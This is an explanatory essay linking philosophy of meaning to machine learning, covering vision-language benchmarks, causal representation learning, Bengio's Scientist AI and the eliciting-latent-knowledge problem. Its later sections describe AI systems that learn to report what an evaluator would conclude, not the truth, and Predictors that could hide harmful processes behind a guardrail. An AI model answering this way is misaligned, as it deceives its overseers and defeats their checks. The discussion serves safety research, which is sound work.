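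This is evidence that images contribute something text doesn't supply, at least in a form that models readily pick up. But a model trained on images usually differs from a text-only model in other ways too. A stricter test compares a text model with a version of the same model trained further on images. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models, including several such pairs. They wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or which way the opening of a 7 faces after it is turned 45 degrees counterclockwise.

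| Text model | Correct | Version that also learned from images | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.89% |

The average gain was 2.32 percentage points. A difference this small could easily be chance in any single pair, but all four pairs differ in the same direction. People scored 86%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The small difference within each pair is harder to explain by the models' age, since both models in a pair are of similar quality.

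Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models' vectors placed a sensory adjective closer to its synonym than to its antonym, for example "small" closer to "little" than to "big". The image-trained versions did about as well as their text counterparts or worse. BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest overall, with 72.21%. CLIP was a close second and scored highest on words for visual qualities.

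One explanation is that text already contains much of the information needed to answer these questions. Yang and colleagues mention that people blind from birth learn a good deal about shape, texture and size from language, although they find it harder to sort animals by colour. Blind people also have touch and hearing, which the text models lack. The questions also tested knowledge that people can put into words, not whether a model would apply "rough" to a pineapple in front of it, which a text-only model could not attempt. Yang's results don't conflict with the blip example, because seeing the lamp helps us work out what a particular speaker means and when she is wrong, while the test questions use words whose meanings the question-setters took for granted.

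To find a speaker's mistakes, a system also has to give its camera enough weight when the camera and the speaker disagree. Statisticians have a rule for how much. If two sources make independent errors whose typical sizes are σ₁ and σ₂, the best estimate gives the first source a weight of

(1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If a caption's errors are typically twice as large as the camera's, the caption should get a fifth of the weight. People combine sight and touch in roughly this way. Xie and Alanwar gave six models images and text that conflicted. As one source became less reliable, the models shifted towards the other, but by only 11 to 82% as much as the rule requires, and many of their answers copied the text. A system that copies the text will call a green lamp red whenever the woman does, even if its camera registers green.

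Xie and Alanwar also found that a system can ignore a source altogether. They tested robot controllers that learn to carry out spoken or written instructions using a camera. In a scene where only the instruction showed which task to do, one controller completed the instructed task 97% of the time. In other scenes, the arrangement of the objects had always gone with a particular task during training. When the researchers changed the instruction in those scenes, the same controller followed it 0% of the time. A controller of another type followed the changed instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%. The first controller's success during training could not have shown that it was ignoring the instructions, because they had always matched the arrangement of the objects.

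## What experiments add

Xie and Alanwar changed a robot controller's instruction, left the objects where they were, and found that its actions did not depend on its instructions. We only want to know what makes a controller act, but we also want to know what a speaker's words mean and when she is wrong, and it is less obvious that experiments like this will tell us.

### Watching a variable and setting it

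Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when somebody forces X to have that value, which is called an intervention. According to *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), observing X leaves its causal relationships as they were, while forcing X replaces whatever normally determines it.

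The television viewers provide an example. It rains half the time, and the screen matches the weather 80% of the time. Suppose a prankster takes over the broadcast and makes the screen show rain every evening. Then

P(raining | screen shows rain) = 0.8, but

P(raining | do(screen shows rain)) = 0.5,

because the picture no longer depends on the weather. An intervention that removes all the usual influences on a variable is *perfect*. If the prankster takes over the broadcast on only some evenings, the picture still partly depends on the weather, and the intervention is *imperfect*.

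The woman who says "blip" had seen only round red lamps and square green ones, so footage of her could not show whether colour or shape prompted the word. An experimenter can put a red bulb in a square lamp and a green bulb in a round one.

| Lamp | How often she says "blip" if colour prompts it | If shape prompts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red and round | 90% | 90% |
| Green and square | 10% | 10% |
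| Red and square | 90% | 10% |
| Green and round | 10% | 90% |

If she says "blip" at a red square lamp three times in a row, the evidence favours colour over shape by 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9). If she is usually silent at both new lamps, the word probably applies only to things that are both red and round.

An observer who waited long enough might film a red square lamp that nobody had put there for the study. But whatever caused the lamp to be red and square might also affect the woman. For example, the railway might use such lamps only at night, when she is tired. An experimenter who chooses the bulb by tossing a coin removes this possibility.

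The experiment separates only the features that the experimenter thinks to vary. If her red bulbs are also dimmer than her green ones, "blip" might mean dim, and she would have to adjust the brightness and try again. Experiments therefore reduce the width problem one feature at a time, and the experimenter still has to decide which features are worth testing.

### Did the experimenter change only one thing?

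An experimenter may also be wrong about what she changed. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a conversation between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will vary as it did before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia tells him that he must have set A as well and should try again. When he finally gets the result she predicted, she takes it as proof that she was right.

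Sofia accepts an action as the right intervention only if its results match her theory, so no result could count against the theory. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that every causal model that fits the ordinary observations passes a test of this kind. Likewise, someone who thinks "blip" is about shape could explain away a "blip" at the red square lamp by claiming that glare from the new bulb made the lamp look round.

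We can avoid this by deciding in advance which actions count as which interventions, but the choice is less simple than it sounds. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that each seem reasonable:

- An action whose effects match those of a modelled intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
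- An action that creates new dependencies between variables counts as no intervention at all.

Together, these requirements bring back Sofia's circular test, so a useful rule has to give up at least one of them. One such rule counts only perfect interventions. Under this rule a model can fail a test, but a clumsy action that cuts one variable off from its causes and only disturbs another may count against a model that describes the system well.

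Sofia keeps her theory by changing what she takes Omar to have done, much as an interpreter could keep her translation of a sentence by changing what she took Karla to believe. But the experimenter can often check separately what she did, for instance by measuring the lamp's outline after changing the bulb.

### Finding variables that nobody has named

In the lamp experiment, the experimenter could already distinguish colour from shape. A learning system with a camera has to find such features for itself. Ordinary photographs aren't enough to separate redness from size, by Locatello's theorem, but interventions can separate them under certain conditions.

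Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, start with images that depend on hidden variables through a polynomial, a sum of products of those variables. Applied to redness *r* and size *s*, their argument goes like this:

1. The system looks for a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct every photograph, using a polynomial of the same degree. Each number on any successful list has the form *ar* + *bs* + *c*, so it may still mix redness with size.
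2. An experimenter takes a further batch of photographs, keeping redness fixed while size varies. The system knows that something stayed fixed in this batch, but not what it was or at what value.
3. The system requires one of its numbers to be the same throughout the batch. Since *s* varies, *ar* + *bs* + *c* can stay the same only if *b* is zero.
4. That number is therefore *ar* + *c*, which is redness with an unknown unit and zero point.

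The result requires that different settings of the hidden variables always produce different images, and that the other variables continue to vary freely while one is fixed. It doesn't depend on how the variables are distributed or which of them cause which. If the relation between the variables and the images is not polynomial, the system needs batches at several fixed values for each variable and recovers the variable only approximately. With imperfect interventions, it may recover variables only in groups.

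The theorem also applies if someone picks out the photographs with one background colour from an ordinary collection, because the proof depends on something staying the same, whether or not anybody set it. The advantage of an experiment is that a person can leave a dial alone without knowing what it controls, whereas to pick out photographs by colour she must already be able to recognise the colour.

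von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the polynomial. For two hidden variables, they need ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable, provided that the ordinary and altered behaviour of the variables don't happen to match in a very special way. For any number of variables, they need two different perfect interventions on each. The system must know which pairs of datasets came from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable it was. It must also know how many hidden variables there are, and the observations must contain no noise and allow someone to work out the hidden variables exactly.

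Even then, the system can't learn the variables' names or scales. It might represent redness by a number that goes down as a lamp gets redder. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that further interventions can't correct this, because for every intervention on the true variables there is an equally simple one on the rescaled variables that produces the same images. The system can still learn which variables influence which, and how strongly.

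Recent work has reduced the number of experiments needed without removing this limit. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show that the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of variables. Each experiment may change several variables at once, and nobody has to plan which ones. They also give guarantees for limited data, whereas earlier theorems often assumed unlimited data. But *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reports that the order and scale of the hidden variables remain undetermined even when the observations are a linear function of them and each intervention is perfect.

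These methods are also much less reliable on real equipment than one might expect from the theorems. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a light tunnel, a tabletop chamber with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarizing filters sit between the lamp and the camera, and turning one relative to the other changes how much light gets through. The researchers set the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the polarizers, so they knew the true variables.

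One method received 60,000 images, including a set for an intervention on each variable. It scored 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on images from a simulator without the noise of real lights and sensors, where 1 means perfect recovery. A second method compared the images with other readings from the tunnel. It recovered the colours but not the polarizer angles, even though some of those readings followed the angles almost exactly. A third method failed on both real and simulated data. An ordinary model trained on labelled examples recovered both the colours and the angles, so the images did contain the information.

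Gamella and colleagues note that a method that fails in the light tunnel will probably fail in harder settings, while success there would prove much less. Their results date from early 2025. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports nearly complete recovery of hidden factors, but from computer-generated images. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results on data from the tunnel, but its model inferred causal links between variables that sensors had already measured, so it didn't have to find the variables themselves.

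### The false broadcast

Suppose an experimenter can change any variable she likes and knows exactly what she has changed. In Ludwig's example, the viewers were watching the ordinary news. Here, on a dry evening, the experimenter instead plays them a recording of a rainy street, presented as live, and both say, "It's raining."

This shows that the picture prompts the words and the weather outside doesn't. It doesn't show whether the viewers made a mistake, because two interpretations of "it's raining" predict the same words. The viewers are right if it means that the screen shows rain, and wrong if it means that rain is falling outside.

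More trials make it harder to defend the correct interpretation, which is that the viewers are talking about the weather. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin every evening to decide whether the screen shows rain. Each viewer's reports still match the screen 90% of the time, but they match the weather only 50% of the time, down from 74% with the real broadcast. If the screen always shows the opposite of the weather, the reports match the weather only 10% of the time. An interpreter who wants to make as many of the viewers' statements true as possible will therefore become more confident, as the trials accumulate, that they are talking about the screen.

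Davidson could reply that a word's meaning depends on its typical causes, and that laboratory evenings aren't typical. But without them we have only the ordinary evenings, which didn't favour the weather either.

We could call the viewers' response an error only if we already knew what it was supposed to match. An experiment shows what a speaker is disposed to say, even in situations that would never arise by themselves. Ludwig notes that an interpreter's theory already has to fit what a speaker *would* do in other circumstances. So experiments let the interpreter collect evidence more quickly, but it is the same kind of evidence that Davidson's account already allows.

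### Telling the viewers

Now suppose the experimenter tells the viewers that the picture was a recording. One of them says, "Oh. So it isn't raining."

| What the viewer does | If her words were about the screen | If her words were about the weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says "It's raining" at the false picture | She is right | She is wrong |
| Withdraws it when she hears about the trick | She gives up something true for no reason | She corrects a mistake |
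| Repeats it when she hears about the trick | She sticks to something true | She ignores a good reason to doubt it |

The withdrawal favours the weather as what the speaker meant, since someone who was only describing the screen would have nothing to take back. The two halves of the principle of charity now conflict, because the presumption that speakers are mostly right favoured the screen and the presumption that they are reasonable favours the weather. The second seems the better guide here, because a sensible person can easily believe a convincing fake but would hardly take back a true description that nothing had cast doubt on.

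But to use the withdrawal as evidence, we have to interpret more than the original sentence. We have to know that the viewer understood and believed the announcement, and that "So it isn't raining" is a withdrawal. If we have misunderstood the tense, she may mean that the rain has stopped, in which case she hasn't admitted a mistake. She may also be agreeing just to be polite to the experimenter.

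Someone who wants to keep the screen in the account could also propose that "it's raining" means that a genuine broadcast shows rain. The viewer would then have been wrong at first and right to take it back. To rule this out, we could switch off the television, take her out into a shower and ask whether it is raining. If she says yes, the interpretation needs another clause, perhaps that a genuine broadcast *would* show rain. Each new test can make the interpretation more complicated, while "rain is falling" needs no changes. We have good reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation because it is simpler, not because a single experiment is decisive.

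If we opened the curtains on a dry street, we would not have to assume that the viewers understood an announcement, but we would still have to interpret what they said next.

### Experiments on lamps and experiments on people

In an experiment on things, the experimenter changes something in the world and records what else changes, for example by changing a lamp's bulb and measuring whether the glass gets hotter. This can separate colour from warmth, but it reveals nothing about the word "blip", because no speaker takes part. In an experiment on a speaker, the experimenter changes what she sees, hears or is asked and records what she says, as Quine's linguist does by pointing to a rabbit and asking "Gavagai?".

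In the blip example, we waited for the woman to speak and had to assume that she denied "blip" whenever she kept quiet. An experimenter can avoid that assumption by setting the lamp to green and asking for assent to "Blip?", although she does need to know which gestures mean yes and no.

But the question can also influence the answer. Suppose the woman says yes to one question in five out of politeness, whatever the lamp shows, and otherwise answers as before. She then assents at

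0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%

of red lamps and

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%

of green ones. The gap of 64 percentage points still shows that colour matters. The experimenter can estimate the politeness by asking about things she is sure the woman would reject, such as "Blip?" in front of a bare wall. Politeness is harder to detect if it depends on what the woman thinks the experimenter wants to hear, but a questioner who can't see the lamp won't give this away.

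Questioning someone about a word can also change what the word means. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which pairs of people communicated by drawing. The drawings turned into arbitrary marks only when the partners gave each other feedback, and people outside the pair couldn't read them. Similarly, if the experimenter frowns whenever the woman says yes to a dim red lamp, "blip" may come to mean bright red between the two of them. The experimenter should hide her reactions if she wants to know what the word meant before she arrived. Davidson's teacher shows her reactions because she wants the child to share her word.

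Combining the two kinds of experiment helps match names to variables, which von Kügelgen's theorem leaves open. A robot that had separated redness from size by changing lamps could show people a red lamp and a green one and ask which is "red". It would then know which of its variables people associate with the word, and which end of the scale they mean. It would still be relying on what people say, and would have to assume that most of their answers were right.

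### At the controls of the light tunnel

The light tunnel is a good test case for how many of a machine's words experiments could connect to things. Gamella and colleagues chose its settings and gave the learning methods only the recorded data, with no human text. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes self-driving laboratories among its topics. Suppose somebody connected a language model to the tunnel and let it choose the settings and read the sensors.

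By changing one control at a time, the model could learn what each does, including that the one labelled R in the manual makes the image redder. But the word "red" would come from the people who wrote the manual and labelled the camera's colour channels. If the red and blue labels were swapped in both places, the model could predict every effect of its actions and still call blue light red. It might detect the swap if it had read how differently red and blue light affect the tunnel's other sensors, but then it would be using more human text to correct the label.

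The polarizers show how an experiment can give a sentence from a textbook something to get wrong. The light that reaches the camera depends on the polarizer angles θ₁ and θ₂ roughly as

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β,

where β is a small constant for the light that leaks through even when the polarizers are at right angles. The squared cosine is a law of optics that the model could have read. It could test the law by turning one polarizer 60 degrees from the other and checking whether the light falls to about a quarter, apart from the leak. If it predicts a half, the camera will show that it is wrong. Turning both polarizers by the same amount leaves the brightness unchanged, so brightness alone gives the model no reason to think there are two angles and not just the difference between them. It can tell them apart from a faint halo of light reflected off the frames, or from the sensors on the polarizers.

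The model's words for the angle and the brightness are therefore connected to things it can change and measure. It may also write that light is an oscillating electric field, or that the law bears the name of a French physicist. It can't test the second statement in the tunnel, and its experiments bear on the first only through a lot of theory it learned from text.

The distance problem arises again with words for things the model controls. When the model sets R to its highest value and writes "The red light is on", it might be describing its command, the light source or the image. An experimenter could secretly disconnect the red light, much as she played the false broadcast to the viewers. If the model then writes "The red light is on" and, after checking the camera, "The light must have failed", it appears to have been talking about the light all along, though it might write the second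 sentence out of habit because it has read many reports of broken equipment. To check, she can disconnect the light on randomly chosen trials and see whether the model withdraws its statement only on those trials. If it does, she has the same kind of evidence as she had about the viewers, and she has to interpret the model's other sentences in the same way.

Jørgensen and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which a language model proposes experiments and a human scientist carries them out and reports the results. The model would still choose what to change, but it would learn every result from the scientist's sentences. If the scientist turned the wrong polarizer and reported turning the right one, the model would have no reading of its own to compare with the report.

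## Keeping reports apart from facts in an AI built to predict honestly

A language model that gets its experimental results from a scientist's sentences can't check them, but it can store them as reports rather than as facts. If the scientist says he turned the first polarizer when he actually turned the second, "He turned the first polarizer" is false, but "He reported turning the first polarizer" is still true. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors have based a proposal for a safer kind of AI on this distinction.

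### A system without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their proposal Scientist AI. They fear that AI systems which pursue goals, or which imitate people who do, will learn to deceive. Scientist AI would only explain data and assign probabilities to statements. One part would generate theories about how the world works, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. In the simplest version, each theory counts in proportion to

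2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

where L is the theory's length in bits. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, so it has to explain the data about a thousand times better to catch up. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the system doesn't pick one of them. It reports an intermediate probability of harm. Bengio and his co-authors hope that people could use such a system to check what other AI systems propose to do.

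*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave the formal version a year later. It describes a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities one would reach by starting from a fixed prior and updating correctly on all the data. The paper calls a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the kinds of theory it considers and the data, and not on the answers' effects, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong. Training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

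### One sentence through the procedure

A system that learns to continue ordinary text learns what people would write, including their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to rewrite every source before training, so that each record is either a factual statement or a communication act. Factual statements cover directly measured values, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proved theorems. A communication act records that someone said something, with the source, place and date. Most text would become communication acts. For example, a record that Bengio said "Hello!" can be true or false, although the greeting itself can't. The 2026 paper sets out what this rewriting has to achieve but gives no working method for it.

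With communication acts alone, the system might learn only what people say. So whenever a record shows that someone asserted *x*, the system must also treat *x* itself as a latent variable and estimate whether it is true. Take a sentence that the authors use as an example of a false claim:

1. The Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions contains the sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²".
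2. The rewriting turns this into a record that the society stated it in 2025. The record is true.
3. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might account for the record. One of them must be the society's sentence without the attribution. Another might be that the society's members believe the Earth is flat.
4. The Predictor assigns each latent statement a probability in the light of all the other records.
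5. Training adjusts the Predictor so that these probabilities help it to account for the records.

By Bayes' rule, a record changes the odds on *x* like this:

odds after = odds before × P(record | *x* is true) / P(record | *x* is false).

The harbour froze in one winter in five, and each diarist was right 90% of the time. If one of them writes "froze", the odds that it froze rise from 1:4 to 9:4, or a probability of 69%. The Flat Earth Society would presumably publish its sentence whatever shape the Earth was, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the record hardly changes the odds. Because each record names its source, the system can learn which sources to trust, as the reader of the three diaries could.

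Bengio and colleagues expect the society's sentence to end up with a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. But a physicist could write the same sentence and be right. According to general relativity, the ground is accelerating upward relative to anything in free fall, and an accelerometer lying on the ground does show an upward acceleration of 9.8 m/s². The society means that a flat Earth is rising through space. That would produce the same reading everywhere, whereas real readings vary from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles. So we can't say whether *x* is true until we know what *x* means in each case.

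The sentence has one truth value whoever wrote it, unless the rewriting adds enough context to tell the two meanings apart or the Explainer proposes that the society uses the words in its own way. Bengio and colleagues rely on this single truth value. They expect the system to learn one representation for both a fact and the content of claims about it, because one fact can then explain what many people have said. The scheme separates what people say from what is true by assuming that people mean the same things by the same words. It can allow for Karla being wrong about rabbits only after somebody has decided that her word means "rabbit".

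### What the 2026 paper proves and what it assumes

The paper proves that the Predictor will hardly ever be confident about something when the posterior is not. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that training brings the Predictor as close as we like to the posterior on almost all the questions people will ask.

The main theorem is about danger. A guardrail withholds any answer that would, by the Predictor's own estimate, raise the odds of some specified harm too much. A Predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with giving no answers at all. Now sort all possible Predictors into groups by their score on the training objective, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C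 be the most that training can multiply that share by. At every stage of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

For example, with invented figures, if at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a hundred times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000. If a finite C exists, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small but don't prove it. They expect a small C mainly because training contains no signal about the consequences of answers, so it doesn't directly favor dangerous Predictors.

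They also assume that a correct model of the world is among those the prior allows, and that the data eventually reveal whatever observation could reveal about it. Two other premises matter more for meaning, and the authors describe both as empirical, to be tested on any system that somebody builds:

- With enough data, the best explanations will give a central role to facts about the world, and not only to facts about what people say.
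- The trained Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify it.

They suggest tests that include giving the Predictor the same claim once as a fact and once as something people say, and checking that it assigns the same probability to paraphrases and translations of a claim. The translation test is weaker, because a Predictor that took "the harbour froze" to mean that people would say it froze could misread the German translation in the same way and still give both the same probability.

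### Trusted statements and shared causes

A factual statement can settle whether the harbour froze in one winter in five or in four winters in five, which the three diaries left open. For example, one trusted record might show that it froze in a particular winter when all three diarists wrote "froze". If the harbour froze in one winter in five, the chance of a freeze in such a winter is 99.5%. If it froze in four winters in five, which would mean the diarists are usually wrong, the chance is 0.5%. The record therefore favours the first possibility by about 182 to 1.

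The table in front of Davidson's child does a similar job, but it is an object, not a statement, so he and his teacher can both respond to it before he understands any language. A trusted record, by contrast, helps only if the person who supplies it already knows what it means. If the keeper of the record used "froze" for open water, the diarists' reader would choose the wrong possibility just as confidently.

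The trusted statements also serve the purpose that charity serves for the radical interpreter. Bengio and colleagues assume that the factual records are all true, and their system then works out how often each speaker is right. So they apply a stricter form of charity to a much smaller set of sentences, many of which would come from instruments.

Instruments go wrong too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a weather station whose anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and always shows "no wind". In an invented example, 5% of days are calm and the anemometer jams at zero on 1% of days, regardless of the weather. It then shows zero on 5.95% of days, and the wind is blowing on 16% of those. If an engineer enters "There was no wind" for every zero reading, some of those statements will be false. The system can't correct them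 from later evidence, because it treats trusted records as certain.

She could instead enter "The anemometer showed zero", which is always true. But then the wind itself becomes a latent variable, and the system has to estimate the anemometer's reliability just as it estimates a diarist's. The distance problem returns, because someone has to decide whether a record is about the wind or the reading. The paper's example of a factual statement, that the Earth orbits the Sun, is even further from a reading, since astronomers inferred it from many observations using a theory. But under the paper's rules, scientific theories that people have put forward should enter the data as communication acts. The authors accept that the rewriting will sometimes make mistakes, and they recommend checks on the data and more cautious answers where the stakes are high.

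### The diamond in the vault

Even if every trusted statement is true, a system can learn to answer questions in the wrong way. The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. The system may have information that the cameras don't show. People want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. It could learn either of two ways of answering.

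| What happens | What the cameras show | Answer that reports the facts | Answer that reports what a viewer would conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training cases are all like the first two rows, both ways of answering fit every label, and more cases of the same kind would not help. A few careless labels would make things worse. If ten of a thousand training cases involved photographs that nobody noticed, a system that reported the facts would match 990 labels, while one that reported what a viewer would conclude would match all 1,000.

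The distance problem arises here too. The diamond and the picture on the monitor are links in the same causal chain, which ends in the label a person gives. Training shows that the system's answers match the labels, but not which link the answers are about. If we looked for the last common cause of the answers and the labels, we would often choose the picture, as we did with the television viewers.

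People could stage some thefts, using photographs to fool viewers, and label them correctly. That would rule out a system that reports what a naive viewer would conclude, but not one that reports what a viewer who checks for photographs would conclude. The second system would still be wrong when someone used a different trick. Like the false broadcast, a staged theft shows what prompts an answer but leaves open what the answer is about.

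Further questions help less here than they did with the television viewer who took back her remark about the rain. A system that reports what a viewer would conclude would also take back its answer when told that the picture was a fake, because a viewer would. We would have all the evidence we used to interpret her, but the system would still answer "yes" whenever the trick went unnoticed.

### The impossibility result

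Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most likely given what it observes. If a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, his answer is honest but not truthful. An "evaluation simulator" gives whatever answer its evaluator would think correct, like the system that reports what a viewer would conclude.

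Their main theorem has these conditions:

- Training rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right during training but makes mistakes in at least one situation outside it.
- For all the developers know, training could produce any system that does as well as possible in every training situation.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, which aims to agree with the evaluator, instead of an honest system, which aims to tell the truth. The proof relies on the evaluator always being right during training, so that exactly the same behaviour achieves both goals. An evaluation simulator's answers will be wrong wherever the evaluator is wrong.

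A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator, as in the example of the ten unnoticed photographs. The theorem also assumes that the system's answers don't change the environment they describe.

The main theorem shows that training of this kind can't guarantee an honest system, not that honest systems are impossible or even unlikely. The third condition matters most, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favoured honest systems. Friedl and colleagues offer no such method. They suggest basing some of the feedback on a system's internal workings, whereas their result concerns feedback based only on what a system does.

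They also simplify language by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This sets aside the problem that Davidson started from. Without these assumptions, the system that says "yes" when the camera shows a photograph might be answering honestly. It might use "The diamond is there" to mean that the diamond looks to a viewer as if it is there, which would be true. We had the same choice with Karla. The theorem shows that even when people and a machine already agree on what every question means, the people can't be sure that their feedback will make it answer honestly.

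### Whether a predictor can be safe anyway

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. The results do not fit Scientist AI exactly, because no evaluator rewards its Predictor for each answer, and the Predictor's training objective has only one best solution, the posterior. If training reached that solution, there would be no choice left between an honest system and a simulator.

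But the choice between meanings could arise within the posterior. If every trusted record about the vault came from someone watching the cameras, two theories would fit those records equally well. In one, "The diamond is there" is true when the diamond is in the vault. In the other, it is true when a viewer would conclude that it is. The prior would then favour the shorter theory. Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory with a hidden meaning is longer and usually fits the rest of the data badly, including measurements, paraphrases and what other people say. If the second theory were 20 bits longer, the odds for the first would be about a million to one. But the difference might be much smaller. Most of the system's data consist of things people said, so it needs a detailed theory of what people conclude anyway. Reusing that theory might add only a few bits, and three bits would give odds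 of only eight to one.

The data scheme has an advantage over training on labels because it gives the system separate statements for "The diamond is there" and "A viewer said that the diamond is there". A record of a jeweller's test showing that a stone everyone called a diamond was glass would teach the system that the second statement can be true when the first is false. Like the captain's letter about the ice, that record doesn't depend on what viewers said.

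Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their system has to state its explanations in ordinary language, and the probabilities it gives to the steps feed into its answer. An explanation that didn't support the answer would make those probabilities inconsistent, and the training objective penalises that inconsistency. They concede that the system might have knowledge it can't put into words.

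They reply that a Predictor can still be safe. If a hidden process inside it were steering towards a harmful outcome, either the process would show up in the explanations, or the Predictor would have to make many wrong safety judgements that fitted together. To illustrate how rare the second case should be, they describe a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation, while the Predictor judges every turn to be safe. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They stress that the figures are only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't require independence.

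This is a good answer to the fear that a Predictor might be pursuing a hidden plan, because such a plan needs many particular errors and nothing in training rewards them. It works less well if the errors have a common source, as they did when all the diarists relied on the harbour master. If a Predictor takes "harmful" to mean "what a reviewer would call harmful", it will misjudge every turn that would fool a reviewer. That one misreading is enough to make a Predictor dangerous, so the share of dangerous Predictors is at least the share that has it, which might be one in a hundred.

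The posterior might also contain the misreading. A Predictor that matched it perfectly would then make no error by the theorem's standard. Because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, that Predictor could also qualify as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They also restrict their safety argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction. The diamond case falls outside that argument because one wrong "yes" would be enough to let the thief get away.
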